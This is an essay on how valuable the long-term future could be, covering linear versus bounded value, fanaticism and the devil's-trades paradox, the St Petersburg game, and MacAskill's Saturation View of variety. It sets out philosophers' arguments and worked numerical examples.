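If value is linear, very few possible futures may come close to the best, but the future can still go very well. Forethought separates how rare an outcome is among the possibilities from how likely it is to happen, and gives two examples. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Natural selection produced wings more than once, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for them.

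MacAskill's estimates are judgements rather than model outputs, and he has revised them in light of this point. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised the figure to nearly 10%, and after more analysis settled on 5–10%.

An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and almost nothing otherwise, or a certainty that 7% of all resources will go to the best use. The difference matters for Dichotomy, a thesis that Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines. Dichotomy is the view that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific very high value. One argument for it is that the best goods are far better, per unit of resources, than almost all others. But even if they are, the future isn't all or nothing unless a civilisation puts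 all its resources to the same use. If groups with different values each control some galaxies, any value in between is possible, and trade between the groups could raise the total.

One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that the target is narrow but questions whether to aim at it. The reader compares society to a ship crossing a sea with better and worse regions, and suggests improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones, since it will probably never reach the ideal island. Such improvements also matter on a linear view, where raising the efficiency of every star from 1% to 2% of the best adds as much value as moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the best feasible future. Moorhouse, answering questions in the same thread, cautions that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best one's value would still contain real joy,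 freedom and discovery, which might far exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far.

### When scale makes up for poor use

The best use of resources can be just as specific on a bounded view as on a linear one, but a large civilisation can make up for using them badly if the limit is low. Using all 10^22 reachable stars at a billionth of the best efficiency is equivalent to putting 10^13 stars to their best use. That scores almost exactly 1 on the bounded function 1 − 2^(−r), but one in a billion on a linear view. The scores would be the same if a civilisation put one star system in every billion to its best use and produced nothing of value elsewhere.

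With a higher limit, more of the resources have to be used well. If it takes ten billion well-used stars to get halfway to the limit, a full Milky Way at 1% efficiency scores only 0.29, though all the reachable stars at 1% would still score almost 1. These figures assume that poorly used resources produce too little good, rather than something bad, such as suffering. If they produce suffering, extra scale multiplies the suffering too.

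## Tiny chances of vast value

If value is linear, a guaranteed Common-sense utopia is worse than any gamble with more than a 1 in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around every reachable star and extinction otherwise. Tossing 73 heads in a row is slightly more likely than that, so on this view it would be better to take the gamble at those odds than to keep the utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why linear views can seem fanatical with a milder gamble, which has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, that gamble is still about 10^17 times as good as Common-sense utopia.

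### What fanaticism is

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends a precise version of the idea in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020). Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that an ε chance of V, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

Linear value implies this when combined with expected-value theory, which ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. The gamble's expected value is ε × V, which exceeds v whenever V exceeds v/ε. If every extra happy life adds the same amount of value, enough lives will always make V that large. If value has an upper limit M, no prize is large enough once ε is below v/M. So under expected-value theory, fanaticism holds exactly when value has no upper limit.

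Wilkinson's main example is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000, which will certainly prevent one death if it goes to a malaria charity. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The argument also works with a large enough finite number. Expected-value theory favours the research, even though the donor will almost certainly have let someone die without achieving anything.

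A view can reject fanaticism and still give up Common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of a much better future. The definition of fanaticism lets the prize grow without limit, but the reachable universe limits the prize in this gamble. A bounded function whose limit lies far beyond what the reachable stars could provide does not imply fanaticism, yet it accepts nearly the same odds as a linear view. The logarithmic function implies fanaticism because it has no upper limit, but it rejects the 1 in 10^22 gamble.

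### The devil's trades

Fanaticism follows from a series of trades that each look sensible, though many people would reject it on sight. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a story. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

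| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

After 50,000 trades, the person is almost certain to die that night. Each ticket seems better than the one before, but the last seems far worse than the first.

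Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good prospects are must have at least one of three unattractive features.

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff, and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the original payoff for certain. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff x for which a slight drop in the chance of getting it cannot be made up for by any increase in its size.
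- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If timidity is false, every slight drop in probability has a payoff that more than makes up for it, so a finite series of improvements leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If betterness is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, and recklessness follows. Beckstead and Thomas also reply to the suggestion that small steps might approach some critical probability without ever crossing it. Once the probability is close to the critical value, one slight step reaches it and the next goes below it.

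Tomi Francis's summary of the paper gives everyday examples of both errors. It would be too timid to stay at home without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and it would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

The bounded function 1 − 2^(−r), where r is the number of well-used stars, illustrates timidity. Ten stars have a value of 0.99902, while a 0.999 probability of all 10^22 stars has an expected value of 0.999, which is slightly less. Someone who accepts this function would therefore refuse to exchange ten stars for the whole reachable universe if the exchange carried a 0.1% risk of extinction. With 74 stars, they would refuse even at a risk of 1 in 10^22. Someone with linear values, by contrast, would accept near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of all the stars.

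But the paradox does not show that anyone has to accept the original gamble. Starting from one star, the devil can offer only 22 tenfold increases before the reachable stars run out, and after all 22 trades the chance of success is still 98%. Getting from certainty to 1 in 10^22 at 0.1% a step takes about 50,600 steps, so to end with 10^22 stars, each step would have to increase the number of stars by only about 0.1%. It is not obvious that 0.1% more stars is worth a 0.1% lower chance of having any, so someone can accept all 22 tenfold trades and still refuse the smaller ones.

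### Wilkinson's argument for accepting it

Wilkinson uses a similar chain of trades, with lives saved instead of years. He concedes that a critic could reject it by saying that, past some point, no prize makes up for a slightly lower chance. He therefore adds arguments intended to show that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it.

One is a dilemma about scale. Scale Independence says that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Wilkinson thinks the choice between one unit of value for certain and a 90% chance of two should have the same answer as the choice between ten for certain and a 90% chance of twenty. The bounded function violates Scale Independence, because it ranks the gamble above the certain option with one and two stars (0.675 against 0.5) but below it with ten and twenty (about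 0.9 against 0.999).

Anyone who keeps Scale Independence but rejects fanaticism must be extremely sensitive to probabilities. There must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the slightest benefit at the higher one. If the threshold were one in a million, a barely noticeable benefit with exactly that chance would be at least as good as trillions of happy lives with a very slightly lower chance. People can rarely estimate probabilities well enough to know whether they are above or below such a threshold.

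Wilkinson defends Scale Independence by saying that each extra dollar may matter less than the last, but each extra unit of moral value cannot, because a unit of value is always worth one unit. This is persuasive if value means something like the total happiness in the world. It is much less persuasive if gambles define value, because we then have to describe the two prospects in stars or lives, and whether each additional star or life adds the same value is the question at issue.

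His final argument depends on uncertainty about events that nobody can change. It applies stochastic dominance, which Gustafsson and colleagues apply to each person's wellbeing, to total value. One prospect is then better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. This condition holds in almost every decision theory, including those that allow caution about risk.

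Suppose a safe option adds 1 unit of value for certain, and a risky option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding some vast amount. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level of total value, and a higher chance for some level. Considered alone, neither option dominates the other. But the total also includes the value of the past, which you may be very unsure about. Suppose your uncertainty about it follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero with a scale of 1,000 units. The safe option then raises the chance that the total is above zero by about 0.03 percentage points, because only a small part of the curve lies within one unit below zero. The risky option raises it by 0.05 points, because half of the curve lies below zero and the vast gain moves a thousandth of that half far above it. If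 the possible gain is large enough, the risky option also does better at every other level, so it stochastically dominates the safe one.

Someone who rejects fanaticism will therefore sometimes have to choose the risky option because of what they don't know about ancient history. Wilkinson's example is the Indus Valley civilisation (about 3300 to 1300 BCE), which archaeologists know less about than ancient Egypt. If years of research settled how good life there was, the person would go back to saying that the risky option was no better. They know in advance that this would happen whatever the research found, but until they do the research they have to say that the risky option is better. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and considers the implication more absurd than fanaticism.

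Refusing fanaticism may also make less practical difference than it seems. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) showed that with enough background uncertainty, stochastic dominance alone supports most of the plausible recommendations of expected-value theory. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks a reasonable person's uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the right shape and is great enough to favour long shots down to odds of at least one in a billion. That range easily includes the 0.001% gamble, but 1 in 10^22 is far outside it.

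### Objections to fanaticism

The main objection to fanaticism is that it is unbelievable. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, mock jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in a hundred chance of a false match as with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% risk of a catastrophic loss. But this evidence also weakens the chain of trades, which depends on the intuition that a 0.1% lower chance is a small loss. If people cannot judge small differences in probability, their confidence that they should accept each of the devil's offers is suspect too.

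The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once. The usual defence of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-billion bet to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this objection has force for choices about one's own life. In morality, he argues, many people are making such choices, and if they all maximise expected value, some of the long shots will succeed. That reply does not help with Common-sense utopia, because if the gamble fails, humanity is extinct and cannot try again. About 10^22 separate civilisations would have to take the bet for one success to be likely.

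The philosopher Nicholas Smith also objects that people cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any sensible decision rule must allow a margin of error. Every theory lets people ignore outcomes with probability zero, so with a margin of error they may also ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson answers that this new rule needs its own margin of error, which lets people ignore anything below 2ε. The same reasoning then lets them ignore anything below 3ε, and so on until they may ignore everything.

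Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who discusses Beckstead and Thomas's paradox on his blog, treats decision theory in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results. This may be good advice for someone facing the devil's offers in the paradox. It is less useful for comparing futures, because it doesn't specify the size of prize, or the odds, at which the tool stops working.

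### What the arguments prove

Fanaticism is also hard to reconcile with the principles that its defenders rely on. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) reconstructs Beckstead and Thomas's argument from distant galaxies. Suppose that a 99% chance of a billion happy lives is better than a 1% chance of a million, which is hard to deny. Now suppose there is also a distant galaxy that nobody can affect, and that it will contain a million happy lives in exactly the cases where the larger local gamble succeeds.

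| Prospect | 99% of cases | 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Larger local gamble | 1 billion | 0 |
| Smaller local gamble | 0 | 1 million |
| Distant galaxy | 1 million | 0 |
| Larger gamble plus distant galaxy | 1.001 billion | 0 |
| Smaller gamble plus distant galaxy | 1 million | 1 million |

If separability holds, the distant galaxy is irrelevant, and the larger gamble is still better after the galaxy is added. So a 99% chance of 1.001 billion lives is better than a million lives for certain. The same reasoning applies at every step of the devil's chain, which rules out timidity and leaves recklessness.

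Russell replies that full separability cannot be true if only the number of happy lives matters, because it contradicts stochastic dominance in lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. The Indology Objection has a similar problem. It assumes that if one option would not be better than another no matter what you learned, it isn't better now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so Wilkinson's premises cannot all be true.

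Both arguments can be repaired by weakening their principles. For example, fanaticism still follows if separability is restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes. But the reason for believing in separability was that distant events we cannot affect are irrelevant, and that reason does not depend on the number of possible outcomes. Russell thinks the restricted principles are much less compelling than the originals and does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, maintains that the premises of the distant-events argument can be defended against these objections.

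Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism in every form, for both gains and losses, conflicts with three modest assumptions: that "better than" never runs in a circle, that a weak form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. If value has both an upper and a lower limit, either the last assumption is false or the improvements become so small that tiny differences in probability outweigh them.

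### Three ways to refuse

One way to refuse the gamble on Common-sense utopia is to say that value is bounded, with a limit low enough to rule out pursuing tiny chances of vast value. The main drawback is timidity, which includes refusing to risk ten stars for a chance at 10^22.

The function 1 − 2^(−r) also has a less obvious problem with bad futures. Russell shows that if the past never changes which option is better, the function has to keep bending downwards for bad futures as well as good ones. A future with ten star systems' worth more misery than happiness scores 1 − 2^10, or −1,023. A 1 in 1,024 chance of that future is enough to cancel out a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of the best possible future. The more misery a future contains, the smaller the chance of it needed to do this, so the view is fanatical about avoiding bad outcomes even though it is not fanatical about pursuing good ones.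 Adding a lower limit would fix this, but the past could then change which option is better.

Another way is to keep goodness linear and adopt a more cautious rule for choosing between gambles. The best-known rule is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, from *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble with two outcomes, it takes the value of the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of the improvement and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of a gain adds only a quarter of the gain's value.

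Squaring probabilities does little to protect Common-sense utopia, since a 1 in 100 billion chance of the best feasible future would still match it. For it to take an even chance to match Common-sense utopia, r(0.5) would have to be about 10^-22. But r depends only on probability, so the same number would apply to small decisions, and an even chance of saving a billion people would be worse than saving one person for certain. Because such a rule satisfies Scale Independence, it cannot be very cautious in decisions about galaxies and reasonably bold in everyday ones. It also avoids fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, only if r treats some probabilities above zero as zero.

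Another drawback of risk-weighting is that it can make a person's choice depend on when they learn something irrelevant. Suppose a coin is tossed, and tails gives three good galaxies whatever anyone chooses. If it lands heads, the person chooses between two galaxies for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of three and a 20% chance of none. With r(p) = p², someone who has seen heads prefers the two galaxies (2 against 0.64 × 3 = 1.92). Before the toss, the same person prefers a plan to gamble (0.81 × 3 = 2.43 against 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25). They know that if the coin lands heads, which is the only case in which the plan matters, they will wish they had planned to take the two galaxies.

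The remaining way is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton recommends this, and the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed a version in the eighteenth century. The difficulty is choosing a threshold. A threshold of one in a billion rules out the 1 in 10^22 gamble but not the 0.001% one. Ruling out the 0.001% gamble takes a threshold above 1 in 100,000, but people sensibly wear seat belts on short trips to guard against much smaller risks. The linear view also prefers a 10% chance of the best feasible future to Common-sense utopia by an enormous margin, and no small threshold rules out that gamble.

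Ignoring small probabilities can also mean ignoring large risks. If the threshold is one in a million, and a disaster with a 1% chance could happen in 20,000 equally likely ways, each way has a chance of one in two million, so a rule that considers each way separately ignores them all. Grouping the ways together avoids this, but then the theory needs a principle for which outcomes to group. Russell also points out that if two options differ only in an event below the threshold, the rule counts them as equally good even when one turns out strictly better in that event. According to Wilkinson, Smith's preferred version sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. This avoids these problems in ordinary cases, but only because the rule then ignores no outcomes, so it doesn't prevent fanaticism.

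Tarsney's theory in *Exceeding Expectations* avoids endorsing the gamble but has a different drawback. If stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices, then without much background uncertainty a long shot is neither better nor worse than a safe option. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because it gives no reason against taking the gamble.

### Caution and the count of near-best futures

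Whether refusing the gamble makes near-best futures more common depends on what "value" means. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish two ways of understanding expected-value theory. On the first, there are already facts about how much better one outcome is than another, and the theory is a rule for combining those facts with probabilities. On the second, which they associate with John Broome, the size of the difference has no clear meaning until we define it in terms of gambles.

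Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale is of the second kind, so its scores already include risk aversion. Someone who gives the utopia 0.5 because they dislike the gamble, and then demands better odds than 50% because gambles are risky, counts their risk aversion twice.

If goodness has its own measure, such as total happiness, then how many futures are nearly the best is a separate question from which risks are worth taking. Common-sense utopia could contain 10^-22 as much goodness as the best feasible future, with very few futures containing nearly as much as the best, and it could still be right not to risk common-sense utopia for a chance at something better. Wilkinson allows for this by distinguishing expected value from expected utility, where utility is an increasing function of value that may flatten out. Russell adds that it is not always possible to distinguish a claim about how good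 things are from a claim about how to weigh risks, because doing so requires a scale of goodness that does not come from gambles. Happiness might provide one, but it is harder to see what would for a view that also values freedom, variety and knowledge.

The score from gambles is the right one for setting priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of reaching Common-sense utopia and will otherwise go extinct. One project would raise that chance to 81%. Another would give humanity, if it survives, a 1% chance of the best feasible future instead of the utopia. On the bounded function 1 − 2^(−r), the first project adds 0.005 and the second adds 0.004. On the linear function, the first adds 10^-24 and the second adds 0.008. Someone who thinks goodness is linear but uses 1 − 2^(−r) as their utility function therefore chooses the first project, as does someone who thinks goodness itself is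 bounded. The person who thinks goodness is linear would still say that Common-sense utopia contains almost none of the goodness the future could have.

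## Arguments that value has an upper limit

An upper limit on value would justify refusing to gamble with Common-sense utopia, but that is a weak reason to believe in one. Philosophers have also argued for a limit from direct judgments about good futures, gambles with infinitely many outcomes, the value of variety, and the ethics of population size. Even a sound argument for a limit would not show that near-best futures are more common unless it showed that the limit is low.

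### Judging the utopia directly

The simplest argument is that when people imagine Common-sense utopia, it seems to them to hold more than a negligible part of all possible value. If such judgments are evidence about value, value levels off long before a civilisation uses every star.

This judgment doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose the choice is between Common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of an equally happy society twenty times as large, with extinction otherwise. The gamble is twice as good on the linear view, yet many people would keep the utopia. The logarithmic function also favours the utopia, because it gives the larger society only 4.4 times as much value. The example therefore supports concave value but not a limit. The bolder judgment that the utopia has more than half the value of the best feasible future counts against the logarithmic function, but it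 isn't evidence about how value behaves beyond the stars within reach.

The usual reply is that intuition is unreliable at large scales. Russell and Isaacs (2020) make this reply about gambles with enormous prizes in *Infinite Prospects*. They cite an experiment in which one group offered to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group offered to pay to save 2,000. People who can't feel the difference between those numbers are unlikely to feel the difference between one star and 10^22 stars. Russell and Isaacs add that people care more about losses than about gains they miss, and a question about giving up a utopia presents it as something to lose.

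Imagination may also affect where the limit seems to fall. An ancient Roman might have thought that a happy empire of fifty million people had most of the value there could be. Eight billion people living equally well could then add little, which few people today would accept. The linear view also relies on intuitions, such as the thought that a distant person's life matters as much as a nearby person's, but that thought concerns one life at a time, which is easier to judge than the total value of a cosmos.

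### A game worth more than any of its prizes

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli published a puzzle about a gamble with an infinite expected payoff. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, then 1/8 × $8), so the sum is infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, many commentators agree with the philosopher Ian Hacking that few people would pay even $25 to play.

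Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people who have more of it. If the value of a prize is its logarithm, the game is worth only $4 to someone with no other money. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so larger prizes bring the puzzle back. If heads on toss n pays e^(2^n) dollars, the logarithms of the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected value is infinite again. For any value function without an upper limit, some set of prizes makes the expected value infinite. Unlike the direct judgment, the puzzle therefore distinguishes bounded value from value that grows more and more slowly but without limit.

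Russell and Isaacs argue that the game raises a worse problem than its high price. Their character Lin values money linearly and always prefers a prospect that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. A version of the game that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if no heads has appeared, is worth $n to her. The full game is better than every such version, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so anything she values above all finite sums, such as true love, is better than the game. Therefore, nothing Lin could have for certain is exactly as good as a ticket to play.

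This leads her to a certain loss. Lin has a ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 to swap it for one that depends on another coin. The ride to the stranger costs only $50, so she goes. At the door she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and worth more than $116 to her, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid.

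Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call Countable Independence, an extension of the independence axiom to infinitely many prospects. If each prospect on one infinite list is at least as good as its counterpart on another, then a lottery over the first list must be at least as good as a lottery over the second with the same probabilities. The first lottery must be better if some prospect on the first list is better than its counterpart and has a positive probability.

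The proof that this rules out Lin's preferences is short. Call the St Petersburg game G.

- A lottery that gives the prizes $2, $4, $8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is G itself.
- A lottery that gives G with probability 1/2, G with probability 1/4, G with probability 1/8 and so on is also G.
- G is better than each of its prizes, so by Countable Independence the second lottery is better than the first.
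- It follows that G is better than G, which is impossible.

Anyone who ranks gambles by expected value and whose value function has no upper limit faces a game of this kind. Russell and Isaacs think the reasons for accepting the ordinary independence axiom support the extended one equally well. People who violate either can end up paying to avoid information, or ignoring the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows more.

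The result is slightly weaker than an upper limit on value, because it also permits a supreme good infinitely better than ordinary goods, provided that value has a limit at each level. For example, someone might rank outings by the chance of visiting the aquarium and use the chance of visiting the park only to break ties. These preferences satisfy Countable Independence but violate continuity. The scale from extinction to the best feasible future assumes continuity, so on that scale the result implies an upper limit.

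Russell and Isaacs say they are "not sure what to think" about their own conclusion. The philosopher Vann McGee objected that if value has a limit, there must be some date after which a thousand years of utter happiness is worth less than a Snickers bar today. Another case from the literature is Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it brought enough extra years. His preferences seem reasonable, but no bounded function fits them.

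### Whether physics settles the matter

Someone with linear values might answer that nobody could run the St Petersburg game, because the prizes would exceed what the universe contains. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that under known physics, anyone can achieve only a finite amount of value. They calculate, for example, that the Milky Way could store at most 10^134 bits of information. They point out that because nothing travels faster than light, the matter a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so exponential growth in value can't continue forever.

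But they concede that they can't assign zero probability to being wrong about this, and even a tiny chance that physics allows the game gives a linear valuer an infinite expected value. Russell and Isaacs would add that a theory of rational preference should cover situations that never arise. A limit on what anyone can achieve also doesn't raise Common-sense utopia's score, because the linear scale already assumes a finite number of stars.

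### Infinite values of different sizes

Ord thinks it is a mistake to put an upper limit on value in order to handle infinite gambles, because the limit also changes the answers in finite cases. Someone who accepts a limit can no longer hold that one more happy life adds the same value however many people there are. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) keeps value unbounded and changes the arithmetic instead.

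Ordinary arithmetic has only one positive infinity, so it makes a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game as good as playing it for certain. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes. He gives each endless sum the hyperreal number that corresponds to its sequence of running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he calls the corresponding number ω (omega). The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then exactly 2ω.

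Ord values the St Petersburg game by multiplying each possible payoff (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) by its probability and adding the results. The running total rises by one at each power of two, so it is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 over the first eight payoffs. The full sum is the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. This is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, and a 50% chance of playing is worth exactly half as much.

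Ord gives up the axiom of continuity. Suppose the game pays in happy lives. Continuity requires that some probability of playing it be exactly as good as creating one happy life for certain. But any ordinary probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite value, gives more than one life. Ord suggests either dropping the axiom or letting probabilities be infinitely small. He also gives up the principle that a prospect can't be worth more than all of its possible outcomes, so his theory still allows Lin's wasted trip.

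Another problem is that adding up the game's value toss by toss gives ω instead of its logarithm, so the answer depends on the order of the sum. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, prove that unbounded gambles cause problems even between tickets with identical odds. Take a St Petersburg ticket X and toss a separate coin. On heads, ticket Y pays 2 and ticket Z pays twice what X pays. On tails, they swap. Y and Z each have exactly the same odds as X, yet together they always pay 2 more than twice what X pays. Ord's method uses only the odds, so it values all three tickets equally, which means the value of a pair of tickets can't always be the sum of their separate values.

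Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical. His best guess is that the remedy is to limit what people are morally required to do, so that an option may be better without anyone being obliged to choose it.

So unbounded value requires giving up principles that look secure in finite cases. But the argument from infinite gambles doesn't show how high a limit would be. A limit of 10^30 stars satisfies Countable Independence just as a limit of one star does, and with a limit that high, value is linear in practice.

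### When good lives become too similar

The argument from variety explains where a limit might come from. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers people whom technology has freed from boredom. They might still run out of objectively interesting things, and their lives might be worse for it. Something similar could be true of a civilisation. If lives add less value the more they resemble existing ones, and there are only so many kinds of good life, value levels off as the kinds run out.

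Cosmos Institute criticised this idea when it objected to theorists who try to derive the best future. Its target was Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft in which MacAskill sets out a theory he developed with Tarsney. The draft compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

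Most theories of population imply that Homogeneity is better. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person makes some people better off and nobody worse off, so it improves the world. The resulting world has the same number of people at the same level as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good if only those numbers matter. Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject one of these steps.

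MacAskill gives several reasons for preferring Variety. Few people with extraordinarily long lives would choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. The first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems to matter more than a later replica. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, a forum post, similarly argues that it is hard to care much more about a hundred identical universes than about one. Variety also helps people learn and is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what is valuable, but MacAskill doubts that these benefits fully explain the preference.

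The theory treats the possible kinds of experience as points on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each experience lights up its own point and the area around it, in proportion to how good it is. Each area's brightness has an upper limit, and the value of a world is the total brightness of the map. In MacAskill's toy version, the map is a grid of nine cells. If the total intensity in a cell is x, its brightness is x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. Copies of one life can light at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6 however many there are, while a varied world can approach 9. Barely good lives light only the central cell, so their total value stays below 1 however many there are, and the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

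This also gives people a reason to stop accepting the devil's trades, because at some point ten times as much happiness can only come from adding more lives like the ones that already exist in abundance.

Valuing variety doesn't guarantee that total value has a limit. Even if each kind of life can contribute only a limited amount of value, the total is unbounded if there are infinitely many kinds and enough of them can contribute a substantial amount. MacAskill's theory excludes this by assuming that the maximum values of all the kinds add up to a finite total. He allows that people might accept this assumption mainly because the resulting theory is attractive.

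Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some lives worse and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept such changes too. A reader of that post suggests that if relationships with different people make a life go better, the best thing to copy would be a whole community. Copying an improved Earth many times seems much less bleak than copying one person. If that is right, the replication argument still works with planets as the units copied.

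### How many kinds of good life there are

Whether variety makes value level off early depends on how many kinds of life or experience there are and how many lives of one kind it takes before another adds little. MacAskill suggests that approaching the limit would take trillions of trillions of different kinds. He also mentions that it might take 10^36 copies to get even halfway to the limit for a single kind.

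These numbers are only illustrative, but they make a great difference to Common-sense utopia. If a hundred billion people are alive at any time, each life lasts a century, and the society survives for five billion years, about 5 × 10^18 people will live in it. Similar societies around every reachable star would contain about 5 × 10^40 lives in total. The table applies the toy version's brightness formula to whole lives and assumes that each civilisation spreads its lives as evenly as possible over all the kinds.

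| Kinds of good life | Lives that take one kind halfway to its limit | Utopia's share of the limit | Share of the limit with all reachable stars | Utopia's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10^24 | 1 | 2.5 × 10^-6 | almost 1 | 2.5 × 10^-6 |
| 10^24 | 10^36 | 5 × 10^-42 | 5 × 10^-20 | 10^-22 |

In the last row, even a civilisation that used every star would be far below the limit, so value is linear in practice. Common-sense utopia comes close to the best feasible future only in the first row, and the assumptions there favour the utopia. A human society is unlikely to include every kind of good life, and MacAskill says that a joyful and diverse future might still achieve only a small fraction of possible value if it lacked alien or AI-like forms of life. He concludes that eutopia would be "a very narrow target". If he is right, very few futures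 may come near the upper limit on value even if there is one.

Counting experiences instead of lives, as MacAskill prefers, makes the utopia look somewhat better. At one experience per second, its people would have about 10^28 experiences, enough in principle to cover 10^24 kinds. But most of those experiences would be very similar.

The number of kinds also depends on how different two lives must be to count as separate kinds. If only exact copies add nothing, a life with 136 background details, each with two options, has about 9 × 10^40 versions, which is more than all the lives in the last example. A civilisation could then avoid the limit by changing the colour of a few objects. MacAskill rejects this view because it implies that the best future is a vast number of nearly identical lives. On his own view, a second copy is worth almost as much as the first, and near-copies lose value in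 the same way as exact ones.

MacAskill mostly treats distances on the map as choices a theorist makes to fit considered moral judgments. Cosmos Institute objects that a map drawn this way will give whatever results its makers want. The criticism is strongest where the theory needs numbers. The preference for Variety over Homogeneity is a reason to think that similarity matters, but it doesn't show whether there are a trillion kinds of good life or 10^24.

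### Variable-value theories

In other theories, the limit depends on the number of people rather than the number of kinds. The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed in 1983 that an additional person adds much value to a small population and little to a large one, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a theory of this type in 1989. These theories are appealing because another happy child would seem to matter more if humanity had shrunk to a thousand people than if it numbered many billions.

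A simple version multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off, such as 1 − 2^(−n/h), where n is the number of people and h is the number that takes the function halfway to its limit. If h is ten billion, then ten billion people with a wellbeing of 10 have a value of 5, and no number of people with a wellbeing of 0.1 can have a value above 0.1. The theory resembles total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

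Once the population is large, Ng's theory also has the faults of the average view, since adding a few miserable people can count as better than adding many happy ones. The Egyptology objection applies to it too. MacAskill points out that on Ng's theory, the value of two populations together almost never equals the sum of their separate values, whereas on MacAskill's theory it does if the two are different enough.

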